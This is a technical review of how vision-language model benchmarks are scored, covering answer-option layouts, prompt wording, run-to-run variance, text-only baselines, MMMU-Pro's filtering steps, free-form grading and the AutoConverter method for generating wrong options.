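Two of the experiment's awkward layouts are in common use. A-OKVQA's standard layout labels options "(a)" and puts each on a new line, and the MMMU benchmarks and MME-RealWorld-Lite use "(A)". The extremes of the experiment could still look artificial, because few benchmarks label their options with Roman numerals separated by semicolons.

The results are much more stable when the options are labelled with capital letters followed by a dot, a colon or a single bracket. In all nine such layouts on A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision comes first, Qwen2.5-VL second, Qwen2-VL third and Phi-4 fourth. Only the last three places change, among models a few points apart. With "(A)" labels and commas between the options, however, Qwen2-VL drops to last place at 65.9%, because over a fifth of its replies are no longer valid labels. Large gaps between these models are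 therefore reliable if a benchmark avoids double brackets and unusual labels, but small gaps are not.

### The wording of the instruction

*Promptception* varied the instruction as well as the layout. It tested 61 prompts on ten models and three benchmarks, one of which uses videos. The baseline prompt was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Other prompts contained spelling mistakes, a request for step-by-step reasoning, an offer of a 100-dollar tip or a threat of a penalty. Accuracy changed by up to 15% for some prompts and models.

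The two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more sensitive to the prompt than the eight open ones. They usually scored higher than with the baseline prompt when they had room to reason, while the open models did best with short instructions. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL2.5-38B scored 59.3% with the baseline and GPT-4o 53.5%. Averaged over the prompts, without the top and bottom tenth of the scores, the two were almost level at 57.9% and 57.8%. The baseline had therefore understated GPT-4o's ability by telling it to answer directly.

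Some of this variation reflects models following the prompt, not instability. One prompt told the model to act as a careless student who often overlooks visual details, which cut the proprietary models' accuracy by about half. Another suggested that option A had a 25% chance of being correct. A model that follows such prompts should score differently, but a paraphrase leaves the task unchanged and should not affect the score. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested seven models on safety questions with two possible labels. Paraphrases that kept the same output format accounted for 87% of the variation between prompts, so fixing the format would have removed little of it.

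*Promptception* also recommends "(A)" for open models, the style that cost about 6 points on average in the 48-layout experiment. Different scoring rules probably explain much of the contradiction. In a manual check of two models, *Promptception*'s two-stage extraction picked the right letter from over 99% of replies, while the 48-layout experiment accepted only the bare label. *Promptception* also excluded scores below 80% of the baseline from its averages for open models, which would hide a collapse like LLaVA-OneVision's.

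Evidence on newer and larger models is more reassuring. *EPIC-Bench* (2026), which measures how well models locate things in images, tested 11 models on 920 questions, using a plain prompt, a request to think step by step, and a longer set of reasoning instructions. GPT-5.5's score stayed within half a point, and the average across models moved by about one point. But Pelican1.0-VL-72B fell from 35.8% to 24.4% when told to think step by step. Gemini 3 Pro also took the lead from GPT-5.5, which was 0.7 points ahead with the plain prompt and about 2 points behind with the other two. None of these prompts changed the labels or punctuation of the answer options, so this is only indirect evidence about layout.

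### Random seeds and repeated runs

A score can change even if the prompt stays the same. SR (2025), in *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks*, trained LLaVA-1.5 five times with different random seeds, the numbers that control the chance elements of training, and then five times with the same seed. SR did the same for the second stage of training of InternVL2.5 in four sizes, and tested the resulting models on 14 benchmarks. The standard deviations for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in points, include these:

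| Benchmark | Questions | Different seeds | Same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 14,233 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| MMMU | 10,495 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MM-Vet (free-form) | 217 | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| V\*Bench, position questions | 76 | 4.22 | 0.75 |

The same seed doesn't produce the same model, because the training software doesn't perform every calculation identically each time. On MMMU and ScienceQA the variation was even larger with a fixed seed, probably by chance, since a standard deviation from five runs can easily be off by a third.

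SR points out that researchers often credit a new design with a gain of 0.5 to 1 point. If a model's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two versions trained once each has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.4 points. A half-point gain on MMMU could then easily be luck, as could a two-point gain on MM-Vet. This variation matters for claims about training methods, but much less for rankings of finished models, because users get one particular set of weights and a retrained model is a different model.

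Scores also vary between repeated tests of the same trained model because it chooses words randomly. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills, the rest affects only the few questions on which the model gives two answers almost equal probability. *Promptception* ran its open models three times on the 1,500 questions of MMStar and found a standard deviation below 0.3 points, much smaller than the effect of changing the prompt.

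*VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports much larger variation. It tested five proprietary models five times on 210 questions, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.2 points. GPT-4.1 averaged 60.2% with a standard deviation of 4.0. If each answer had an independent 60% chance of being correct, the standard deviation would be only about 3.4, so the runs probably differed in more than the model's choice of words, or five runs were too few to measure the variation well. The models ranked in the same order throughout, with gaps of about 4 points or more between adjacent models.

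### One fixed layout for every model

The simplest remedy for layout effects is to give every model the same prompt, as MMBench does. This makes the scores comparable and easy to reproduce, but they still favour models that happen to handle that layout well. On A-OKVQA, the model ranking in the standard layout had a correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by average score over all 48 layouts.

The choice of layout therefore needs a better reason than habit. For text-only questions, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that accuracy can change by up to 11% depending on whether the tokenizer joins the space after "Answer:" to the letter that follows. Joining them improved accuracy for most models, so the paper recommends that everyone do so. The study of 48 layouts similarly advises designers to check that the tokenizer keeps the bare labels as separate tokens, and to publish the layout. A tolerant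 extraction rule that reads "(a)" as "a" would also prevent the worst drops in score.

### Each model's best layout

Testing each model with the layout that suits it shows what the model can do, which is useful for someone who will choose one model and tune the prompt anyway. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) argues for this approach because developers optimise their prompts in practice. In its tests, rankings with default and optimised prompts were weakly related, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation based on pairs of models) below 0.5. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that the best of several prompts raised accuracy by 6% on average over a fixed baseline and changed the ranking on five of seven text benchmarks.

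Comparisons are fair only if every model gets the same amount of tuning. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), which studies models that turn text into vectors for search, found that some models' published scores were near the top of the range they achieved over many prompts, while others' were near the bottom. Choosing the best layout using the test questions themselves would also inflate scores, for the same reason that publishing only the best of many private versions inflates a rating in the arena.

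Designers can avoid this by choosing the layout on separate questions. In the layout experiment, the researchers picked each model's best layout on the 200 questions of HRBench-4K and reused it on other datasets. On A-OKVQA, this raised the scores of LLaVA-1.5 by 65 points, LLaVA-OneVision by 48 and Qwen2-VL by 41. On the other datasets the average change was under 1 point, and on V\*Bench it was slightly negative. The method prevents very low scores but adds little if the standard layout already works. An easier way is to ask the model which layout it would prefer. Six of the seven models chose layouts that ranked well above average, but Phi-4's choice had an average rank of 34 out of 48.

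### The average and its spread

The third remedy is to test several layouts and publish the average with the range of scores. This treats all models alike and shows which ones depend on the layout. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that, on most of its tasks, the top three of 16 text models changed when they were ranked by their average or maximum score over paraphrased prompts instead of their score on the original prompt. On one task, two models tied for first place with 0.74 on their best prompts but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15.

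A model's average depends on which layouts are tested, and its rank can also depend on how the scores are summarised, as A-OKVQA shows. LLaVA-OneVision leads in 33 of the 48 layouts, but its average is only 81.3%, behind Qwen2.5-VL (86.8%) and Qwen2-VL (82.0%). Roman numerals and small letters lower its average about equally. It averages 71.9% with Roman numerals, and 72.6% with small letters because its scores with "(a)" lie between 3.8% and 42.4%. LLaVA-OneVision ranks first by median, and second when the highest and lowest tenth of the scores are dropped, as in *Promptception*. None of these rankings is the true one, because there is no agreement on how much a failure with Roman numerals or "(a)" should count.

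Designers can reduce the problem by settling on a short list of ordinary layouts before they see any results. They also have to separate the model's mistakes from the scoring program's. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small text models with five prompt variants, but it excluded the variant that changed the format from its measure of spread because the scoring program caused that variant's effect on one dataset. Publishing the share of valid replies for each layout would let readers make the same distinction.

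Testing many layouts takes more computation and sometimes doesn't change which model comes out on top. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model on the text-only test MMLU with every prompt template it tried. But most models' scores on individual subjects varied by about 10 points between templates. One sensible layout may therefore be enough for an overall ranking with wide gaps between models, while a leaderboard for a single ability needs several.

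A range of scores across layouts is less useful to someone building a product around one prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), which introduced a method for estimating this range, acknowledges that using one format that works well enough is valid in that case.

### Scoring without labels

Likelihood ranking avoids labels because the model never sees the list of options. SR tested whether a version of it would make LLaVA-1.5's scores vary less between training runs. The standard deviation fell from 0.62 to 0.29 on ScienceQA and from 0.22 to 0.18 on MMMU. On SEED-Bench it rose from 0.32 to 0.82, and accuracy dropped from 66.4% to 48.6%. SEED-Bench's original method is likelihood ranking, and scores from that method are not comparable with scores from lettered prompts, even for the same model and questions.

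## What the answer options give away

Most multiple-choice benchmarks print the options in the prompt, which in any layout narrows the possible answers to a few. A model that has understood little or nothing of the picture can sometimes work out which option is correct, and its score then overstates its ability to understand images.

### How a list of options helps

The simplest way answer options help a model is by letting it rule some of them out. In one MMBench question, the model must decide whether two arrows in a picture point the same way, and the options are "Same", "Not the same" and "Can't judge". Question writers rarely ask something that can't be answered from the picture, so a model can rule out "Can't judge" without looking and have an even chance of guessing right between the other two.

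Subject knowledge also rules out options. One MMMU question shows a virus infecting a bacterium and asks for the five stages labelled A to E. Each option lists the stages in a different order, and only one matches the order in textbooks. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, replied that it could not see the image and then correctly chose that option.

Options can also reveal the answer through their length or wording. Writers may word the correct option more carefully, which makes it the longest or most precise. They also tend to make wrong options by changing parts of the right one. In the fruit question, two of the four options mention four apples, and three add up to six pieces of fruit. The only option with both features is the correct one, "4 apples and 2 bananas". A model that chose the option with the most in common with the others would get this question right without seeing the picture.

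A model can also work backwards from the choices. If a diagram leads to an equation for *x* and the options are 3, 5, 7 and 9, a model that can't solve the equation can try each number. If a chart question offers 12, 48, 75 and 90, a model that sees only that the bar reaches about halfway up the axis can pick 48, though that reading would be too rough for a free-form answer.

Some of the help is harmless, because the options also show what kind of answer is expected. "What is the man holding?" could be answered with "a racket", "a tennis racket" or "sports equipment", and the options show how specific the answer should be.

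*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of exam-style questions, includes a manual check of 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini answered correctly without the image. In some, the text contained most of the information needed to solve the problem. In others, the model could rely on subject knowledge, eliminate options, or reconstruct the answer from the form of the numbers or the usual layout of such a diagram. So only part of the leaked information comes from the options, and the rest comes from the question itself. To separate the two, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, adds a test that keeps the image and the options but removes the question.

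### MMBench without its images

The usual check is a text-only baseline. While collecting questions for MMBench, Liu and colleagues gave each one to several leading language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, without the image. If more than half of the models answered correctly, a person inspected the question and removed it if it didn't need the image. On the finished test set, text-only GPT-4 scored 2.9% under circular evaluation.

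Liu and colleagues call this a random-level result, and the expected score from guessing supports that description. Rotating the answer options of the 1,292 development-set questions gives 4,876 prompts, an average of about 3.8 options per question. A model that guesses independently in every pass would score between 1.1% and 3.2%, depending on how many questions have two options and how many have three.

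But circular evaluation makes this a lenient test of the questions. A text-only model that is right 41% of the time in each of four independent passes would score about 2.8% (0.41⁴ ≈ 0.028). The text could therefore reveal a good deal about the answers and still produce a score like GPT-4's. A reply that the image is missing counts as wrong, which lowers the score further. GPT-4 was also one of the models used in the filter, so the filter was most likely to have removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer without the image. A different model might find clues in the remaining questions that GPT-4 missed.

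### The three steps of MMMU-Pro

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, rebuilt MMMU after finding that text-only models could answer some of its questions. They did this in three steps:

1. **Drop questions that text-only models can answer.** Four open language models answered every question ten times without the image, and had to choose even if they objected that they needed it. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times. The researchers dropped the question if at least three of the four models could answer it, then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 from each of 30 subjects.
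2. **Widen the list from four options to as many as ten.** GPT-4o wrote new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the result twice. The reviewers also removed 70 questions with no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730.
3. **Put the question inside the image.** Annotators displayed each question on a screen with varying backgrounds and fonts, then took a screenshot or a photograph. The model receives only this picture.

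The filter rarely drops a question because of lucky guesses. A model that guesses afresh each time gets more than five of ten tries right on only 2% of four-option questions, and three of the four models would have to do so on the same question. But the filter keeps many questions that don't need the image, because a question stays even if two of the four models answer it correctly every time without the image.

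The scores, in percent, fell at every step:

| | MMMU validation set | After the filter, four options | Up to ten options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 |
| Human experts, middle estimate | 82.6 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
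| Random choice | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |

GPT-4o lost 4.4 points at the first step. Some of that loss is unrelated to the images, because questions that three text-only models can answer are probably easier for every model, and the two question sets also differ in their mix of subjects and formats.

GPT-4o's score fell most in the second step, by 10.7 points. Fewer lucky guesses explain about half of the loss. If GPT-4o knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, its 64.7% with four options corresponds to knowing 53% of the answers. With the longer list, it would then score 59.0%, a fall of 5.7 points. The other 5 points roughly measure how much the short list helped GPT-4o in ways other than luck, such as by making it easier to eliminate wrong options. Part of this remaining loss may also come from new wrong options that are more tempting than the old ones.

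The third step keeps the options but tests whether the model can read them from a photograph. GPT-4o lost 4.3 points and VILA lost 21.8, which left VILA close to random choice.

The human scores are estimates. Yue and colleagues reused the experts' results from MMMU, replaced any answer that had no written solution with a random pick from the longer list of options, and assumed that people do equally well when the question is inside a picture. The small drop in human scores is therefore weak evidence that people don't depend on short lists of options.

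MMMU-Pro's official score is the average of the last two steps, which put GPT-4o at about 52%, 17 points below its MMMU result. By August 2026 the gap had almost closed for the best models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey that also covers leading models from elsewhere, reports top scores of 88.8 on MMMU and 84.6 on MMMU-Pro, both by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had tools available for MMMU-Pro, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Its MMMU-Pro score is above the middle estimate for human experts and just below the highest, 85.4.

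### Newer models guess better

A filter can only remove questions that its own models can answer without the images, and Yue and colleagues' filter used models from 2024. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports what leading models scored without images on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. On every benchmark, each model scored more points without the images than it gained when they were added.

If a model keeps more than half its score when the images are removed, one that reaches 80% on MMMU-Pro would score over 40% without them, more than three times the random rate. Some of those correct answers may come from memory, because MMMU's questions have been public since 2023 and may have been in the training data. Better answer options or a better filter at the time would not have prevented that.

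Benchmarks differ widely in how much their questions depend on images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports an exploratory test of five models on 4,751 questions from ten areas. Adding the image raised accuracy by 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but by only 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test. At least one of the five models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. Five models guessing at random would produce at least one correct answer on 76% of four-option questions, so the 46% is not as bad as it looks.

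On medical questions about images, a text-only model can even outscore a multimodal one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3% on a set of chest X-ray questions, ahead of the multimodal LLaVA-Med-7B with 47.9%, although three other multimodal systems did better. But benchmarks don't always leak their answers. On *MMBU* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, five models without images averaged 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1, and random answers would have earned 0.180.

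### Is 54% on MME a leak?

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models with and without images on MME, POPE and A-OKVQA. These are the scores of four of them, in percent:

| Model | MME, with image | MME, no image | A-OKVQA, with image | A-OKVQA, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92 | 54 | 90 | 51 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89 | 56 | 88 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 | 56 | 84 | 46 |
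| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80 | 50 | 77 | 38 |
| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The text of MME's questions gives away very little. Without the image, Qwen3-VL-32B scores 54% on these yes/no questions, where random guessing would score 50%. Under the guessing formula, a model would score 54% if it knew the answers to 8% of the questions and guessed on the rest. With the image, the same formula puts the share of known answers at 84%.

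The same model scores 51% on A-OKVQA without images. Because each question has four options, that score corresponds to knowing 35% of the answers and guessing the rest. Lan and colleagues describe all models as falling to near chance without images, which is accurate for MME and POPE but not for A-OKVQA.

A rough view of the picture was often enough to answer correctly. When the researchers blacked out three quarters of each image, Qwen3-VL-32B still scored 81% on MME and 72% on A-OKVQA. They also removed images from yes/no questions that had "unknown" as a third option. One of the seven models chose "unknown" for 11% of the questions, and the others never did. The high scores under blind testing are therefore not only a result of forced choice, since these models guess even when they could decline.

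A text-only baseline shows how many of a benchmark's questions a model can answer without the images, but not how it answers them when it has the images. Qwen3-VL-32B can answer half of A-OKVQA without images, but that doesn't mean half of its correct answers with images were guesses. It may look at the image and reach the same answer. Still, a correct answer to a question that doesn't need the image isn't evidence that the model can see, so the baseline limits what the score can prove.

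### Taking the options away

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, ran the opposite experiment, keeping the image and removing the options, on the seven open models from their 48-layout experiment. The models were told to answer each question from the image alone and could write up to 256 tokens. For A-OKVQA and HRBench-4K, a language model rewrote each correct option as a full sentence to serve as the reference answer, and people checked the sentences. V\*Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, already had free-form answers. The text-only model Qwen2.5-32B then judged whether each reply meant the same as the reference.

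In this table, the scores with options are averages over the 48 layouts, in percent:

| Model | A-OKVQA, options | A-OKVQA, free-form | V\*Bench, options | V\*Bench, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8 | 30.3 | 77.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82.0 | 42.0 | 69.6 | 66.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.3 | 33.5 | 62.4 | 61.5 |
| Phi-4 | 80.5 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | 79.4 | 34.5 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
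| Gemma-3-4B | 78.0 | 32.0 | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 39.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL lost 56.5 points on A-OKVQA and went from first place to last. On V\*Bench, most models lost less than 7 points, and LLaVA-1.5 gained almost 8.

LLaVA-1.5's gain from removing the options is an artefact of averaging over layouts, including some in which most of its replies were unreadable. With capital letters as labels, it averaged 38.0%, practically the same as its free-form 39.0%. LLaVA-OneVision scored 73.5% on V\*Bench with capital letters, so removing the options lowered its score by 12 points, compared with 0.8 points when the layouts are averaged.

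In *TRIAD*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 14 models that accept sound as well as text and images. Each of the 327 questions comes with a sentence, an image and an audio clip, and all three are needed to determine the answer. Five annotators checked that any two of the three left at least two options possible. Two judge models graded the free-form replies, and the researchers averaged their scores.

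The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.4% with answer options and 18.4% without them. The other models' scores fell by 45 to 73 percentage points. People who answered 100 of the questions in both formats scored 95.1% with options and 88.4% without them.

*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pictures and prompts designed to mislead them. At the first of its three levels, the picture shows something unusual, such as an object in an unexpected colour, and the question is neutral. At the second, the picture is ordinary but the prompt makes a false claim about it. The third combines an unusual picture with a prompt that insists on the usual version. Half of the 4,026 test items are multiple-choice and half are free-form. A single language model from DeepSeek judged the free-form replies.

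Averaged over V-FAT's levels, 11 of the 12 models scored 2 to 21 points lower without answer options. Gemma-3-12B rose from 46.9% to 55.1%. The wrong options in V-FAT include the answer that common sense or the prompt suggests, so a list of options can mislead a model as well as help it.

### Do the rankings survive?

The scores change so much between formats that rankings are the fairer comparison. This table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark's two formats, calculated from the published scores:

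| Benchmark | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 7 | 0.04 |
| HRBench-4K | 7 | 0.71 |
| V\*Bench | 7 | 0.86 |
| TRIAD | 14 | 0.96 |
| V-FAT, unusual picture | 12 | 0.98 |
| V-FAT, false claim in the prompt | 12 | −0.04 |
| V-FAT, both | 12 | 0.88 |

Rosenthal and colleagues compare model rankings in the two formats and report a Kendall's tau of 0.09 for A-OKVQA, 0.52 for HRBench-4K and 0.67 for V\*Bench. They conclude that multiple-choice results do not directly measure free-form performance. The TRIAD results and most of the V-FAT results suggest closer agreement between the formats. On TRIAD, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first in both, and the seven weakest models keep the same order.

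The A-OKVQA ranking is fragile. Five of the seven free-form scores lie between 30.3% and 34.5%, and with 1,145 questions each has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Small differences in the judge's strictness could reorder these models. Qwen2.5-VL's fall from first to last among them is still large, because it led by nearly 5 points with options. On TRIAD, the order of the top seven models is clear with options, but without options their scores fall within 3 points of each other and their order is mostly noise.

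V-FAT's second level fails for a different reason. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses between what the picture shows and the false claim in the prompt, while in the free-form version it has to explain the scene after being told the false claim. Going along with a false claim is much easier when no option contradicts it. In the free-form version, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 40.4%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 59.6% to 64.6%. The two versions test different things, so there is little reason to expect them to rank models the same way.

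### Does multiple choice overstate ability?

Rosenthal and colleagues also conclude that multiple-choice scores substantially overestimate what models can do. The lower free-form scores support this only if the free-form question has the same right answers as the original and the judge recognises them, and neither condition is certain to hold.

A question in the style of A-OKVQA might come with a photograph of a steaming mug on a bedside table, next to half a lemon and a box of tissues. The question is "What is the person who made this drink probably suffering from?", and the options are a cold, sunburn, a broken arm and a toothache.

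With the options, a model can answer this question correctly without the picture, because a hot drink goes better with a cold than with a broken arm. In that case, the multiple-choice score overstates what the model recognized in the picture. Without the options, a model that recognizes everything in the photograph might answer "a sore throat", "the flu" or "hay fever". The picture supports these about as well as "a cold", which was the single right answer only because of the options. The reference sentence is "The person is probably suffering from a cold." A judge that correctly follows instructions to accept only replies with the same meaning has to reject "a sore throat", so the free-form score understates what the model recognized.

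Questions with several right answers are common in this kind of data. They accounted for about a third of the false negatives that Mañas and colleagues sampled and sorted by cause. V\*Bench questions, by contrast, ask for things like the colour of a named object, which usually has one answer. This fits the very large losses on A-OKVQA and the modest ones on V\*Bench.

A little algebra shows how much help the options must have given if the judge made no mistakes. Suppose that a model gets every question right with options that it gets right without them. Let *f* be its free-form score, *s* its score with options, and *h* the share of the remaining questions on which the options led it to the right answer. Then

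s = f + (1 − f)h, so h = (s − f)/(1 − f).

If the options allowed only blind guessing, *h* would equal the random rate. The scores with options here are averages over layouts with capital letters for A-OKVQA and V\*Bench:

| Benchmark and model | Options | Free-form | Required *h* | Random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench, Qwen2.5-VL | 80% | 65% | 41% | 36% |
| V\*Bench, LLaVA-OneVision | 74% | 62% | 31% | 36% |
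| V\*Bench, Phi-4 | 73% | 63% | 27% | 36% |
| A-OKVQA, Phi-4 | 83% | 51% | 65% | 25% |
| A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 88% | 30% | 82% | 25% |
| A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision | 91% | 33% | 86% | 25% |
| TRIAD, people | 95% | 88% | 58% | 24% |
| TRIAD, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 18% | 88% | 24% |

On V\*Bench, lucky guesses explain the whole loss, give or take a few points. The two formats agree about these models once the scores allow for guessing, and there is no sign of large grading errors or of much other help from the options. (The random rate is high because many of the questions have only two options.)

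On A-OKVQA, guessing accounts for about 17 of the 57 points that Qwen2.5-VL lost. The other 40 are some mixture of further help from the options and correct answers that the judge rejected. If the judge was always right, the options led Qwen2.5-VL to the correct answer on 82% of the questions it couldn't answer without them. That is possible, because partly understanding the picture can be enough to pick the right answer from four. But the related Qwen3-VL models reach only about 50% with options and no picture. If the options helped Qwen2.5-VL no more than that, its true free-form accuracy would be about 75%, and the judge would have rejected correct answers worth 45 points. The data can't narrow this range much. LLaVA-1.5 is also puzzling, since it scored higher on A-OKVQA with options and no image (38%) than with the image and no options (33%).

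Rosenthal and colleagues also showed each model its own free-form answer along with the options and asked it to choose. If two thirds of those answers had really been wrong, they should have misled the models at least sometimes. But LLaVA-OneVision averaged 90.64% with capital letters whether or not it saw its earlier answer. Either most of its free-form answers were compatible with the correct option, and the judge was too strict, or the model ignored them. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

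Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically validate their judge and that it comes from the same family as some of the tested models. Favouritism can't explain the main result, though, because Qwen2.5-VL, a close relative of the judge, lost the most.

TRIAD gives the strongest evidence that answer options inflate scores. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 72 points and human participants lost 7. The human loss is a rough estimate of how much ambiguity and strict grading lower the score of someone who understands the question. When Gemini had the options and the sentence but no image or sound, it still scored 85.7%, close to the 88% that the formula requires. People given the same information scored 41.8%, as expected if two or more options were still possible. The options could have helped Gemini because it was evidently very good at picking the most plausible one,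 which was usually correct.

Even so, Gemini's 18.4% probably underestimates its ability. A judge may reject a long or hedged reply from a model more often than a short one from a person, and two judge models can be strict in the same way. Kang and colleagues recommend reading the free-form scores as "a lower bound". The comparison with people also uses only 100 questions.

Nobody has measured what share of the judge's rejections on A-OKVQA are wrong, but doing so would take little work. People could read a random sample of 200 rejected replies and count how many the picture supports, which would estimate the share to within about 7 percentage points. When people did this for GPT-4o's replies on VQAv2, most of the recorded errors turned out to be correct answers. A string-matching program had graded those replies, so a language-model judge should do better, but how much better is unknown.

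## Methods that combine the two formats

Free-form answers are hard to grade, and answer options can reveal the answer. Three methods try to avoid both problems by converting questions from one format to the other. AutoConverter adds options to free-form questions, so nobody has to judge the replies. ReVeL rewrites multiple-choice questions as free-form questions, and a program can still check most of the answers. Answer matching removes the options and has a small language model compare each reply with the reference answer.

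### AutoConverter: adding options to free-form questions

Zhang and colleagues built AutoConverter because they had found that VQAv2's official rule ranks models almost at random and that two versions of GPT-4o grade the same replies differently. The input is an image, a question and the correct answer. The output is the same question with four options, three of them wrong. GPT-4o does all the work, with a different prompt for each role:

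1. Five proposers write wrong options and explain them. Each imitates one type of error: a misunderstood concept, a misread image, faulty reasoning, mishandled data, or what the researchers call question bias.
2. A reviewer comments on how plausible and difficult each option is. The proposers then revise their options and drop any that are too close to the correct answer.
3. A selector picks the three hardest options.
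4. A checker compares them with the correct answer and scores the question from 1 to 5, where 5 means it is confident that only one option is right.
5. If the score is below 4, a refiner changes the wrong options and the checker scores the question again, for up to three rounds.

In one question, AB is the diameter of a circle and C is a point on the circle, with AC = 8 inches and BC = 15 inches. The model has to find the radius. Angle C is a right angle, so the diameter is √(8² + 15²) = 17 inches and the radius is 8.5 inches. AutoConverter's wrong options are 23 (8 + 15), 17 (the diameter) and 9.5 (17 halved incorrectly).

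### How many converted questions are valid?

Zhang and colleagues converted 9,450 questions from 20 datasets. Six doctoral students then read 2,400 of them, including every question with a score below 5, and decided whether each had exactly one correct option:

| Checker's score | Questions | Read by people | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 399 | 63% |
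| 4 | 635 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 1,101 | 95% |

The score is informative, but it can't replace human readers. Half of the questions with the lowest score were valid. Of the 8,151 questions that scored 5, 5% were invalid. That is about 410 questions, compared with roughly 380 invalid ones among all the lower scores, so reading only the low-scoring questions would miss more than half of the invalid ones.

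The researchers removed every invalid question the students found, which left 9,018. Nobody read roughly 7,050 of the questions that scored 5, so around 350 invalid ones, or 4% of the finished benchmark, probably remain. The students traced 59% of the errors they found to wrong answers in the original datasets rather than to the conversion, and those wrong answers would also distort a free-form score.

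### Are the new options hard enough?

Zhang and colleagues replaced the wrong options in MMMU, MathVista (maths questions about images) and AI2D (school science diagrams) with ones written by AutoConverter. Models scored about the same or lower with the new options. On MMMU, four open models averaged 41.8% with the human-written options, 40.7% with AutoConverter's and 46.0% with options from a single simple prompt. Two of the four scored slightly higher with AutoConverter's options than with the human ones, so AutoConverter's options seem about as hard as the human ones rather than harder.

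Low accuracy doesn't always mean the options are good. Without the refiner, average accuracy fell further, to 37.8%, but the checker's average score also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28. Some of the extra difficulty probably came from questions with two defensible answers.

In *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown tested 27 language models on 15 question-answering benchmarks and found that making the wrong options harder did not reliably stop models from exploiting the options. They also found that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to its mistake. For example, a model that chooses 23 in the circle question may not have added 8 and 15.

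When the developers of ReVeL added five plausible wrong options to each question in SimpleQA, a text-only test of short factual answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 49% to 77%. Lucky guesses among the six options would have raised it only to 57.5%. Zhang and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline for their converted questions, so it isn't clear how much their options reveal about the answers.

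### VMCBench and the ranking test

VMCBench contains 9,018 questions. Twelve of its source datasets were free-form, and eight were multiple-choice datasets that were given new wrong options. The scores of 33 models ranged from 36.4% for Chameleon-7B to 85.0% for Qwen2-VL-72B. Human experts scored 91.7%, and about a quarter of their errors were on ambiguous questions that nobody could answer.

GPT-4o scored 88.7% on the multiple-choice VQAv2 questions in VMCBench. Its free-form accuracy on VQAv2 was 88% after people corrected the grading. The two figures come from different samples, but they give no sign that the answer options inflated GPT-4o's score on these simple questions.

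The more important test is whether conversion preserves the ranking of the models. Zhang and colleagues compared each dataset's multiple-choice ranking with a ranking of free-form answers graded by GPT-4o. These are the rank correlations:

| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.85 |
| OKVQA | 0.71 |
| VizWiz | 0.97 |

The conversion is clearly better than fixed text rules, which reached at most 0.19 on the same datasets. But with 12 models, a correlation of 0.71 still means a model typically moves by two or three places.

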